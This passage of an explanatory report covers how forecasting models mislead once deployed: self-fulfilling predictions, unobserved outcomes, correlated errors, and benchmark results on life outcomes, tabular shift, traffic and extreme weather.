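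Accurate and calibrated models did not prevent this, and neither did using one set of data to choose the placements and another to evaluate them. Models make systematic errors for combinations of person and place that are rare in the records, and an optimiser favours the combinations whose outcomes the models overestimate. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported such gains, all but two used this kind of evaluation. The reported gains could still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one refugee-placement team produced new estimates that do not depend on a model of the missing outcomes.

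### When the forecast changes the outcome

In all the examples so far, the model's predictions do not affect the true risk. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. It uses D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when an organisation acts on a model with parameters θ. The choice of model therefore also determines the data on which the model will be judged.

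High interest rates can make a forecast of default self-fulfilling. In an invented example, the default rate among one group of a bank's borrowers is 3% plus 0.4 times the forecast that sets their interest rate. The bank's old records come from a time when everyone paid the lowest rate, so its first model forecasts 3%. The bank sets interest rates using this forecast, and 4.2% of the group default. Retrained on the new records, the model forecasts 4.2%, and 4.68% default. With further retraining, the forecast rises towards 5%, where it matches the default rate. The model would then pass a calibration check, even though the bank's interest rates cause two of the five percentage points.

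Perdomo and colleagues call the 5% model *performatively stable*. It is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce, and it can be quite different from the stable one. In this example, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.0475. A model that forecasts 0% would have an error of only 0.03, because the bank would charge the lowest rate and just 3% of borrowers would default. "Optimal" here refers only to the chosen measure of error. The 0% forecast is still wrong, and the low rate might lose the bank money.

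Repeated retraining is certain to settle on a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss function, which turns forecast errors into a penalty. γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. For squared error and a single forecast, γ equals β, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The bank's ε is 0.4, so each retraining removes 60% of the remaining gap between the forecast and 5%. With an ε of 1.2, the forecasts would go from 3% to 6.6%, 10.9% and 16.1%, and keep rising.

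Under similar conditions, Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie within a fixed distance of each other. For the bank, that limit is 40 percentage points, far more than the actual gap of five. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which an organisation can search for the optimal model directly. To do so, the bank would have to learn how borrowers respond to interest rates it would never charge under its current model.

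These results also assume that the same model always produces the same data. A recession breaks that assumption, and a bank whose default rate is rising may find it hard to tell how much of the rise it caused.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a hospital gives preventive treatment to anyone whose forecast risk of a heart attack is above 10%. In one group of patients, the risk is 20% without treatment and 8% with it. The first model learned from untreated patients, so it forecasts 20%. The hospital treats the group, and 8% have heart attacks. When the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the forecast drops to 8%, treatment stops, and the risk goes back to 20%. If the hospital retrains every year, these patients get treatment every other year. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler version of this case, in which retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 without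 end. The hospital can avoid the cycle by recording who received treatment and forecasting each patient's risk without treatment.

Before its first retraining, the hospital's model helps prevent twelve heart attacks in every hundred patients. This makes the model look like a failure, because it forecasts 20% and only 8% of patients have heart attacks. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a hospital should sometimes want accuracy to fall, and that good accuracy can hide harm.

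Their main example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital that has treated everyone decides to treat only the patients with the best forecast survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive either way. Under the new rule, six-month survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls from 40% to 20%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

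A calibration check would show that something had changed in both hospitals, but it would not distinguish the harm from the benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the direction of the change in AUC alone cannot distinguish them either. A higher AUC means harm if the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats patients at high risk, but benefit if it used to treat everybody. They prove these results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. They also prove that in this setting a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for deciding treatment.

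### Outcomes that nobody observes

Retraining requires labels, which refused applicants never get. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, and it makes wrongful refusals harder to detect than wrongful approvals. Suppose the model forecasts a 3% risk of default for florists when the true risk is 7%. The lender approves them, more default than forecast, and within a year or so the records show the mistake. If the model instead forecasts 7% for bakers when the true risk is 3%, the lender refuses them all, no baker's loan enters the records, and every later model may repeat the error.

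The loans that the lender did make can also mislead it. For example, its officers may have approved students only after an interview, turning away those who seemed unreliable. The students in the records might then default at 2%, while students in general default at 8%. A model trained on those records without data from the interviews will approve students freely once the officers are gone.

More data of the same kind won't help. Bastani and colleagues note that an evaluation can avoid modelling the missing outcomes only if past decisions were partly random, with known probabilities. A lender that refuses everyone above its threshold has no such randomness unless it approves a few of those applicants by lot, as a randomised holdout.

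Waiting for more data creates a related problem because some people will be harmed before they can be helped. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models an agency with a fixed number of places on a programme to prevent a harm such as eviction. Each month of waiting improves the agency's forecast for everyone still in the pool, but the people at highest risk leave the pool soonest. If ten tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction every month, only one or two are likely to still be in their homes after three months. The people who remain are more alike and harder to rank, so the agency's ranking can get worse even as its individual forecasts improve. The case for acting early is strongest when risks are very unequal or there are many places to give out. Automation makes it easier to act early, but early forecasts are noisier.

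### Errors that arrive together

When many people make decisions, their mistakes partly cancel. Suppose 25 loan officers split the first lender's 6,000 monthly loans equally, and each misjudges default risk by their own amount, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across officers. If their errors are independent, the error for the whole loan book has a standard deviation of one point divided by √25, or 0.2 of a point, which is about 12 defaults a month more or fewer than expected. A single model with the same typical error would be off by about 60 defaults, or $360,000 a month.

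Real officers read the same manual and the same newspapers, so their errors are correlated. With *n* officers, a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the error for the whole book has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the officers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, their combined typical error is 0.57 of a point, or about 34 defaults, and hiring more officers would hardly reduce it. A model with a typical error of half a point would be steadier than these officers together. But a lender that replaces them with a model only as good as one officer will have much worse bad months, even if its average results stay the same.

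Firms that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all five refuse one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model, all five refuse one in ten.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decisions can be worse overall when firms share a more accurate algorithm. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. Under some conditions, each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

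This can happen in a simple hypothetical case. Only one of three candidates is good, and the algorithm is slightly better than a firm's own staff at finding that person.

| Position given to the good candidate | Firm's own ranking | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 55% |
| Second | 30% | 27% |
| Third | 20% | 18% |

A firm whose rival uses the algorithm hires the good candidate 41% of the time if it uses the algorithm too, and 39.6% of the time if it relies on its own staff. If the rival doesn't use the algorithm, the firm gets 44.6% with it and 41.25% without. Both firms therefore adopt it and end up with 41% each, slightly less than the 41.25% they would get if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, after the first firm has either hired the best candidate or found that the top name was the wrong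 choice. Its own ranking would have given it an independent chance to spot someone the first firm missed.

The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how large it can get. With any number of firms and sources of advice, the candidates hired when each firm pursues its own interest are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of sources. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos call this reassuring. This is a worst case, so typical losses may be far smaller. However, the proof requires that the sources are more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens if a shared model systematically underrates some group of good candidates, and it disappears if such bias has no limit. Neither paper models a sudden change in the world, in which every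 firm with the same model would start making the same new mistake at once.

### How many wrong decisions before anyone notices

For a pipeline that nobody reviews case by case, the damage from such a change depends heavily on how long it lasts:

extra wrong decisions = decisions per period × rise in error rate × periods before detection

The first lender makes 10,000 decisions a month. If its error rate rises by 2 percentage points and it relies on twelve-month outcomes to detect the rise, it makes 10,000 × 0.02 × 12 = 2,400 extra wrong decisions. Detecting the rise after two months would reduce that number to 400. Capping automatic decisions at about 1,670 a month would also reduce it to 400, but the lender would have to handle all the other applications another way.

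The formula assumes that the error rate jumps and then stays constant. If it climbed steadily from zero to 2 points over the year, the total would be about 1,200 instead of 2,400. The formula also counts decisions rather than money. If all 2,400 were loans to people who defaulted, the lender would lose about $13.7 million, which is more than it earns in a normal year. If all were refusals of good borrowers, it would forgo $720,000. But twelve months of outcomes would not reveal that those refusals were mistakes. Unless the lender approves some such applicants anyway, the number of periods before detection has no upper limit.

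## Tests on held-out data: lives, tables and time series

Testing on held-out data is the easiest way to find out how wrong a model's forecasts are. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out conditions under which the test score is a fair estimate of the model's error on new cases. The test records must have played no part in building the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be drawn independently from the same population as the new cases. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough. But broader claims, such as that nobody can predict a particular outcome or that a model will work in another city, need further evidence.

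### Predicting people's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that sociologists held in 2017 to find out how well anyone could predict what would happen to a family. The families came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

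None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well. The best R-squared was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R-squared is based on squared errors, so at 0.2 the typical error was still 89% as large as if the team had predicted the average for every family (√0.8 is about 0.89). At 0.05 it was 97% as large.

A regression with only four inputs predicted almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Three inputs described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or a similar measure, when the child was nine.

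The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the rest. An agency that used a second model to check its first would probably have found that both made most of the same mistakes.

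The organisers may have happened to pick six difficult outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. They combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting inputs and 17 types of model, and tried many settings for each type. This gave up to 15,160 models per outcome, and millions in all. The best of so many models may score well partly by luck (the optimizer's curse), so they chose the best model for each outcome on one part of the data and scored it on another.

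The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winner with a regression that used a single input, chosen automatically. The winners' median gain over this regression was 0.01, and they did worse than it for 31% of outcomes. For household income, one of the most predictable outcomes, both scored 0.53.

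Other predictable outcomes included whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). For height, a simple model using only the child's sex scored 0.33, but it matched the complex model's 0.62 when the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine. Scales that combine several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than other outcomes (a median of 0.06 against 0.02), probably because random noise in the separate answers partly cancels out.

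A deployed model could do better or worse than these scores. Agencies often forecast weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and have records on many more people than the 2,121 families used here (the researchers are keeping the other half of the sample for a final check). Both differences could make the agency's task easier. But the training and test families belonged to one cohort that researchers interviewed in the same years, whereas an agency has to train its model on past families and apply it to later ones, when conditions may have changed.

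A model with a low R-squared can still be useful for decisions. In an invented example, a model correctly gives 95% of the lender's borrowers a default risk of 1.3% and the other 5% a risk of 15.6%. Its R-squared is only about 0.05, because nobody can tell which of the high-risk borrowers will default. Yet refusing the 300 high-risk borrowers a month would save the lender about $190,000. It would also turn away about 250 people who would have repaid. A lender might accept that, but an agency deciding which families to investigate should find it much harder to justify.

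### Who will have a child?

Predictions about people's lives could be poor because lives are governed by chance, or because researchers studied too few families or asked the wrong questions. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Births are difficult to predict*. They ran a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

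One part of the contest used government registers covering the whole population, with records of work, income, education, housing and family ties that mostly go back to the mid-1990s. The other used a much smaller survey, which also covered health, values and whether people intended to have children. The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people flagged by the model who did have a child) and recall, or sensitivity (the share of new parents whom the model flagged). A perfect score is 1.

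| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | About 4 million | 987 |
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision of best model | 55% | 91% |
| Recall of best model | 64% | 66% |
| Best F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

Among 1,000 residents, of whom 150 go on to have a child, the best register model would flag about 175 people. Of those, 96 would have a child and 79 would not. The model would miss the other 54 new parents. If a city used it to offer nursery places automatically, nearly half the offers would go to people with no new child.

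The survey's lead is smaller than it looks. Outcomes were known for only 1,382 of its 6,877 respondents in the age range, and births were more common among them than in the population. When the organisers used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data, the share with a child fell from 22% to 15%. After they also adjusted the test set to match, the best survey model's F1 dropped from 0.76 to 0.63. A held-out test can therefore overstate a model's accuracy if the people whose outcomes are known differ from the rest. Still, when both models made predictions for the same survey respondents, the register model had the larger squared error, although it was trained on thousands of times as many people.

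To estimate how much chance limits prediction, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population, copying ages, partnerships and intentions to have children from real survey respondents. Simulated people who had a partner and wanted a child had age-dependent chances of conceiving each month and of carrying the pregnancy to term. The simulation also assigned some births at random to contraceptive failure. A model then predicted the simulated births from age, partnership and intention. Only these three factors and luck affected the births, so the model's remaining errors were due to chance. In the table's ranges for the resulting ceiling on predictive performance, the top assumes that 1% of births come from contraceptive failure and the bottom assumes 17%.

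The true ceiling may well be lower, because real people change their minds, separate or put off trying. It could also be higher, if medical records could explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. Either way, the best real scores are far below the ceiling.

Training on more people would probably not close the gap. The register model gained little beyond about 100,000 training records, and the survey model little beyond about 1,000. Two newer methods, a language model adapted to these records and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on sequences of life events, both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the winning set of decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents.

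Better information improved the predictions. A model that used only the survey question about people's intentions scored 0.64, and 38% of the survey entries beat it. The registers don't record intentions. Adding the register model's predictions to the best survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. An organisation with a disappointing model may therefore gain more from asking applicants one good question than from buying many more records.

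One comparison in the study probably makes the complex models look better than they are. A basic model using age, sex, education, partnership and existing children had an F1 score of 0.19 on the register data, a third of the winner's. But this model predicted a birth only when it estimated the chance at above 50%, while several teams tuned their cutoffs to maximise F1. When just 15% of people have a child, a crude model will rarely estimate a chance above 50%, so a lower cutoff might have raised its score considerably.

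### Tables from another place or group

In these studies, the training and test cases came from the same population. To measure how much distribution shift reduces performance, researchers fit a model on one population and test it on another. This practice is fairly new for tables of records, and *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that the problem had received little attention, although lenders and hospitals rely on such data. For each task, TableShift provides one test set that resembles the training data and another from a different group, such as another region. WhyShift, a benchmark from the same period, focuses on which kind of shift reduces performance.

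Reweighting old records can correct for covariate shift but not for concept shift. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), concept shift is common in tables because they leave out relevant variables, whereas image collections suffer mainly from covariate shift. For example, two applicants with identical records can differ in ways that the table doesn't show, while people in different places will mostly give the same photograph the same label.

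A missing column can create concept shift. Suppose nurses who own their homes default on 2% of loans and nurses who rent default on 6%, in every region. In the north, three-quarters of nurses own their homes, and in the south only a quarter do. A lender that records occupation but not home ownership will see nurses default at 3% in the north and 5% in the south, so the link between being a nurse and defaulting will seem to differ by region. If the lender also recorded home ownership, it would see only a difference in the mix of applicants, which it could correct by reweighting.

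Newer models still have this problem. *Tabular foundation models* are trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a table with known outcomes as examples, they can forecast new rows without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks: repayment of home-equity credit, high levels of lead in children's blood, and voter turnout. The test populations differed from the training data in how many borrowers repaid for the credit task, in household poverty for the lead task, and in region for the turnout task, where the test population was from the American South.

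The gaps in AUC between familiar and unfamiliar populations ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and were largest for lead. The paper concludes that every model got worse, but its own breakdown by type of training includes a few slight improvements. The lending result is particularly uncertain. Loza and colleagues measured accuracy on familiar borrowers with only 278 cases, which gives a margin of error of at least ±0.06 at the AUC values they found (0.70 to 0.74). AUC is also a poor measure for this task because the main change was in the share of borrowers who repaid, and AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers.

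A larger comparison, *Beyond IID* (2026), covers 11 models and 142 datasets. IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the standard assumption about test data. Pretrained table models did best on small datasets that met this assumption. They fell behind well-tuned conventional models on training sets of more than 100,000 rows and on "grouped" data, where the test cases come from sources absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. They also seemed to do worse when the test cases came from a later period, but more than half of those datasets were very large, and the effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for dataset size.

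These results are rankings, so they don't show how much accuracy any model lost. The rankings could stay the same even if every model got 20% worse on later data. Several contributors work for Prior Labs, which develops pretrained table models, so the findings unfavourable to such models are more credible. But one of the company's models, TabPFN-2.6, improved substantially when the researchers skipped a step in preparing grouped data, so part of its deficit may come from the test's design.

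*Beyond IID* also repeated the comparison for two grouped datasets with randomly chosen test rows, so that the same sources appeared in both training and test data. The models' rankings changed drastically. A hospital chain that tests models on random patients from its existing hospitals might therefore choose the wrong model for a hospital it is about to open.

A model's scores can differ more between groups within one population than they fall when the model is applied to another population. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the pretrained model TabPFN had an average score of 79.6 across three populations, but 66.8 for the worst-served group in each. When the model learned from one population and made predictions for another, the average fell by 1.5 points to 78.2, and the worst-group score fell by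 2.6 to 64.2. One version of the paper's adaptation method raised the worst-group score within the three populations to 77.2 without reducing the average, so at least some of the gap was avoidable.

None of these 2026 tests measures covariate shift and concept shift separately, so their results don't show how much of the loss concept shift causes. Concept shift is the more likely cause because missing columns are so common in real tables.

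### Traffic that either flows or jams

A model can also fail at particular times in a familiar place. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three forecasting models already pretrained on many kinds of time series: Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai. The models forecast traffic speeds up to an hour ahead from the previous 14 hours of readings, taken every five minutes. The researchers chose road sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area that often recorded congestion.

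The results fall into three regimes. In free flow, speeds stayed above 55 mph for the whole forecast period, and in congestion they stayed below 25 mph. Everything else counted as a transition. On the Bay Area data, the average error one hour ahead was about 3 mph overall and just over 1 mph in free flow, but 11 mph in transitions. In Los Angeles, it was about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions. The Bay Area averages imply that fewer than one case in five was a transition, which is why the overall error there is so low.

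The models' 90% ranges also failed during transitions in the Bay Area data, containing the actual speed only 55% of the time for Chronos-Bolt, 65% for Chronos-T5 and 72% for Moirai. If transitions were one case in six and coverage was 90% the rest of the time, Chronos-Bolt's overall coverage would be 84%, and someone checking only that figure might miss the problem.

The paper attributes the problem to the shape of the forecasts. Suppose that at 6:45 in the morning there is a 60% chance that traffic will keep moving at about 65 mph and a 40% chance that it will slow to about 15 mph. A forecast with a single peak would center on the average, 45 mph, with a range of perhaps 30 to 60 mph, and miss both likely speeds.

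In this invented example, converting the forecast into a travel time also gives a misleading result. At 45 mph, a four-mile trip takes a little over five minutes. The actual trip will take either just under four minutes or sixteen, and the probability-weighted average is more than eight and a half. An ambulance dispatcher who relies on the 45 mph forecast will plan for a travel time that is very unlikely to occur.

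One correction is to widen the range after each miss and narrow it after each success. This raised coverage in transitions by only about one point or less on the Bay Area data and by at most three points in Los Angeles, because successes in free flow are so frequent that they narrow the range again before the next transition. Adjusting the ranges separately for each regime worked little better, with gains of up to three points. A single range would have to stretch from 15 to 65 mph to include both outcomes in the example, and it would then not help in choosing between them.

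The researchers got better results by changing the shape of the forecast. For each sensor, they looked up how often traffic at its current speed had later jammed or cleared, and replaced some of the model's simulated outcomes with speeds from those past occasions. This raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage in Bay Area transitions from 55% to 71%, and also adjusting the width raised it to 74%. Moirai, which started with the best coverage, gained less than four percentage points from changing the shape. No combination reached 90% on either dataset, and the ranges became roughly 50% to 80% wider.

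Using only past speeds, with no forecasting model, worked surprisingly well in transitions, giving about 82% coverage on both datasets. The method's average error in Los Angeles was 12.9 mph, against about 6 mph for the pretrained models. On the Bay Area data it was 3.11 mph, barely worse than the pretrained models' 3.04 to 3.09 mph, although Wang, Sun and colleagues describe the method as much less accurate overall.

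The 55% figure doesn't by itself prove that the models misjudged the odds, because the researchers assigned each case to a regime using the speeds that occurred after the forecast. If twenty mornings look identical at 6:45 and traffic later jams on one of them, a forecaster could fairly give a 90% range that covers only free-flowing traffic. That range would be right on 19 of the 20 mornings, yet its coverage on mornings that turned into jams would be zero. Low coverage in transitions does show that the models' misses cluster when drivers and dispatchers most need a forecast, and a system that acts on its own will make its mistakes at the same times.

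### When pretrained forecasters do well

Other tests are more favourable to pretrained models. In *Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Soni, Das and Guduguntla (2026) of Google compared three pretrained models with four models trained separately for each dataset. Their main measure was the mean absolute scaled error, where lower is better. It divides a model's average error by the average error, on past data, of repeating the value from the previous day or week.

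| Data | Forecast length | Best pretrained model | Best model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road use | 168 hours | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Exchange rates | 96 days | 2.17 | 2.46 |
| Mixed business and economic series | 14 days | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Temperature of electrical transformers | 24 hours | 1.05 | 0.57 |

Pretrained models did best on road use and exchange rates, tied on the mixed series and did much worse on transformers. But on two other standard measures, percentage error and root-mean-square error, XGBoost was the best model on all four datasets. On the mixed series, its percentage error was 1.4%, against 3.1% for the best pretrained model. An organisation's choice of model could depend on which measure it used, so it should first decide which errors cost it money.

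The pretraining data may also have included some of the test answers. Soni and colleagues acknowledge that developers often pretrain models on these public datasets. If that happened here, the test fails the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, and the good scores partly reflect memorization.

Pretrained models have a clearer advantage when there is hardly any history. In one demonstration, a road sensor had only 48 hours of data. XGBoost could not use its usual inputs, such as the reading from a week earlier, and missed the daily peaks. Google's pretrained TimesFM 2.0 forecast both rush hours. A retailer launching a new product has a similar lack of history. But a pretrained model used without further training can't learn from a lasting change the way a small model refitted every day can.

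Soni and colleagues propose using both types, with a rule that picks one for each series. Sending 30% of 5,089 series to pretrained models gave an average scaled error of 0.970, compared with 0.989 when all series went to them and 1.178 when none did. XGBoost was not among the alternatives tested. The researchers derived the rule from the same series, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

Public contests are arguably fairer, because entrants submit their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. In the Makridakis competitions, a long series of contests in time-series forecasting, purely statistical methods remained competitive until the fourth, when hybrids of statistics and machine learning outperformed them. Machine-learning methods, especially decision trees, did best in the fifth, which used retail sales data.

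In a different type of tournament, forecasters, including language models, give probabilities for public events, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. Success at this doesn't transfer easily to lending or hospital admissions. The organisers write questions with clear answers and fixed dates, and a forecaster can read the news and spend hours on each one. A lender has to judge thousands of applicants who aren't in the news, using a few dozen fields that may be wrong. Tournaments also usually give the same penalty for an overestimate as for an equal underestimate, but the invented lender loses nineteen times as much from one type of mistake as from the other. The simulations by Ashok and colleagues are closer to operational forecasting, and in them even the best language model lost much of its skill on unfamiliar interventions.

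### What a held-out score leaves out

Nobody acted on the forecasts in these tests. The Dutch researchers did not offer anyone a nursery place, and no family in the Fragile Families study received help because a model had predicted an eviction. The tests therefore measure how well models predict outcomes when people are treated as they were in the past. A pipeline that acts on its forecasts changes how people are treated, which changes the outcomes against which later forecasts are judged.

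The score also doesn't measure whether an action will help. Suppose a city can pay for 100 families to see a housing adviser, and it has a perfectly calibrated model of eviction risk. Families in one group have a 40% risk, mostly because they have lost their income, and advice lowers it only to 38%. Families in another have a 20% risk, mostly because of disputes and missed paperwork, and advice lowers it to 10%. The city prevents two evictions if it sends advisers to the families with the highest forecasts and ten if it sends them to the second group, but the model's held-out score is the same in both cases.

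## Rare and record-breaking events: the evidence from weather forecasting

Rare events can cause most of the damage yet barely affect a model's average score, so studying them takes a huge number of forecasts. Weather centres produce enough because they forecast conditions across the globe at least twice a day, and the outcomes are known within days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for each weather variable at each lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), from most of 2020 alone. Forecasting a storm also doesn't change it or prevent anyone from observing the outcome, whereas refusing an applicant means never seeing how they would have done.

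AI weather models can also be compared with strong physics-based models, which calculate future weather from equations for the atmosphere. AI models learn from past data to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, and they repeat this prediction step to forecast days ahead. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older physics-based model.

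### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model called FourCastNet could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed from the 1979 to 2015 training data every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. These were roughly the snapshots containing a cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, and they made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second training set by removing a random quarter of the data but keeping all the strong cyclones. They trained five versions of the model on each of five training sets, including these two, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

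The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. The versions trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast these storms. When Hurricane Lee formed in 2023, its winds rose by 85 mph in a day. Nearly all forecasts from the versions trained on strong cyclones showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's limit for Category 5. Forecasts from the other versions stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. They predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated an error. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken.

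All these versions did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic, from the training data. These versions of FourCastNet correctly forecast that every test storm in that basin would intensify, and forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. They were less accurate than versions trained on all the data, but matched them on three of the 13 Western Pacific storms. Every version also trained on storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressures, but these didn't help the model forecast tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues think this is because heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while the other storms draw on temperature contrasts across the atmosphere.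 FourCastNet apparently needed to learn from strong tropical cyclones, but they could be from another basin.

The study covers one early model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues did not test newer models, but they expect them to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on record-breaking events. They compared the models with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An event counted as a record if it was more extreme than anything seen at the same location in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and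 53,345 wind records over land. Heat records were still only about one in 1,100 outcomes, so they had little effect on the average error.

Across all outcomes in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

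The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts. For example, a model that never forecast more than 38°C would be one degree too low when the temperature reached 39°C and five degrees too low when it reached 43°C. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but by far less, and its error on cold records hardly grew. The AI models tended to be wrong about the same cases as each other, as did the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge.

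The study's press release, KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), warns that such underestimates could delay or prevent public warnings. But Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the study, calls the AI models an "older generation" in Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026). These models give one number per forecast, while newer ones give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities. The difference matters because of how developers train the older models.

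### Why squared error mutes extremes

Developers usually train single-number weather models to minimise squared error. If *Y* is the uncertain outcome, with mean μ, the expected squared error of a forecast *x* is

E(*x* − *Y*)² = Var(*Y*) + (*x* − μ)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero when *x* = μ. The best forecast by this measure is therefore the average of all possible futures, even if that average is unlikely to happen.

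In a hypothetical example, a city opens cooling centres whenever the forecast for tomorrow is 40°C or higher. Opening them costs $50,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm if it gets that hot, so it is worth doing when the chance of at least 40°C is above 10%. Tomorrow has ten equally likely futures, with temperatures of 34, 34, 35, 35, 36, 36, 37, 38, 41 and 42°C. A perfect model trained on squared error forecasts their average, 36.8°C, so the centres stay closed. A pipeline that used all ten futures would calculate a 20% chance of at least 40°C and open them.

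Lowering the trigger to 36.8°C would not fully solve the problem. On another day, all ten futures might lie between 36 and 38°C with the same average, and the city would open the centres unnecessarily.

Muting can also make a model look worse on extremes than another model with exactly the same information. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) considers an outcome with a standard deviation of 1 and a forecast with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the outcome. If both have a mean of zero, the mean squared error is

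1 + σ² − 2ρσ

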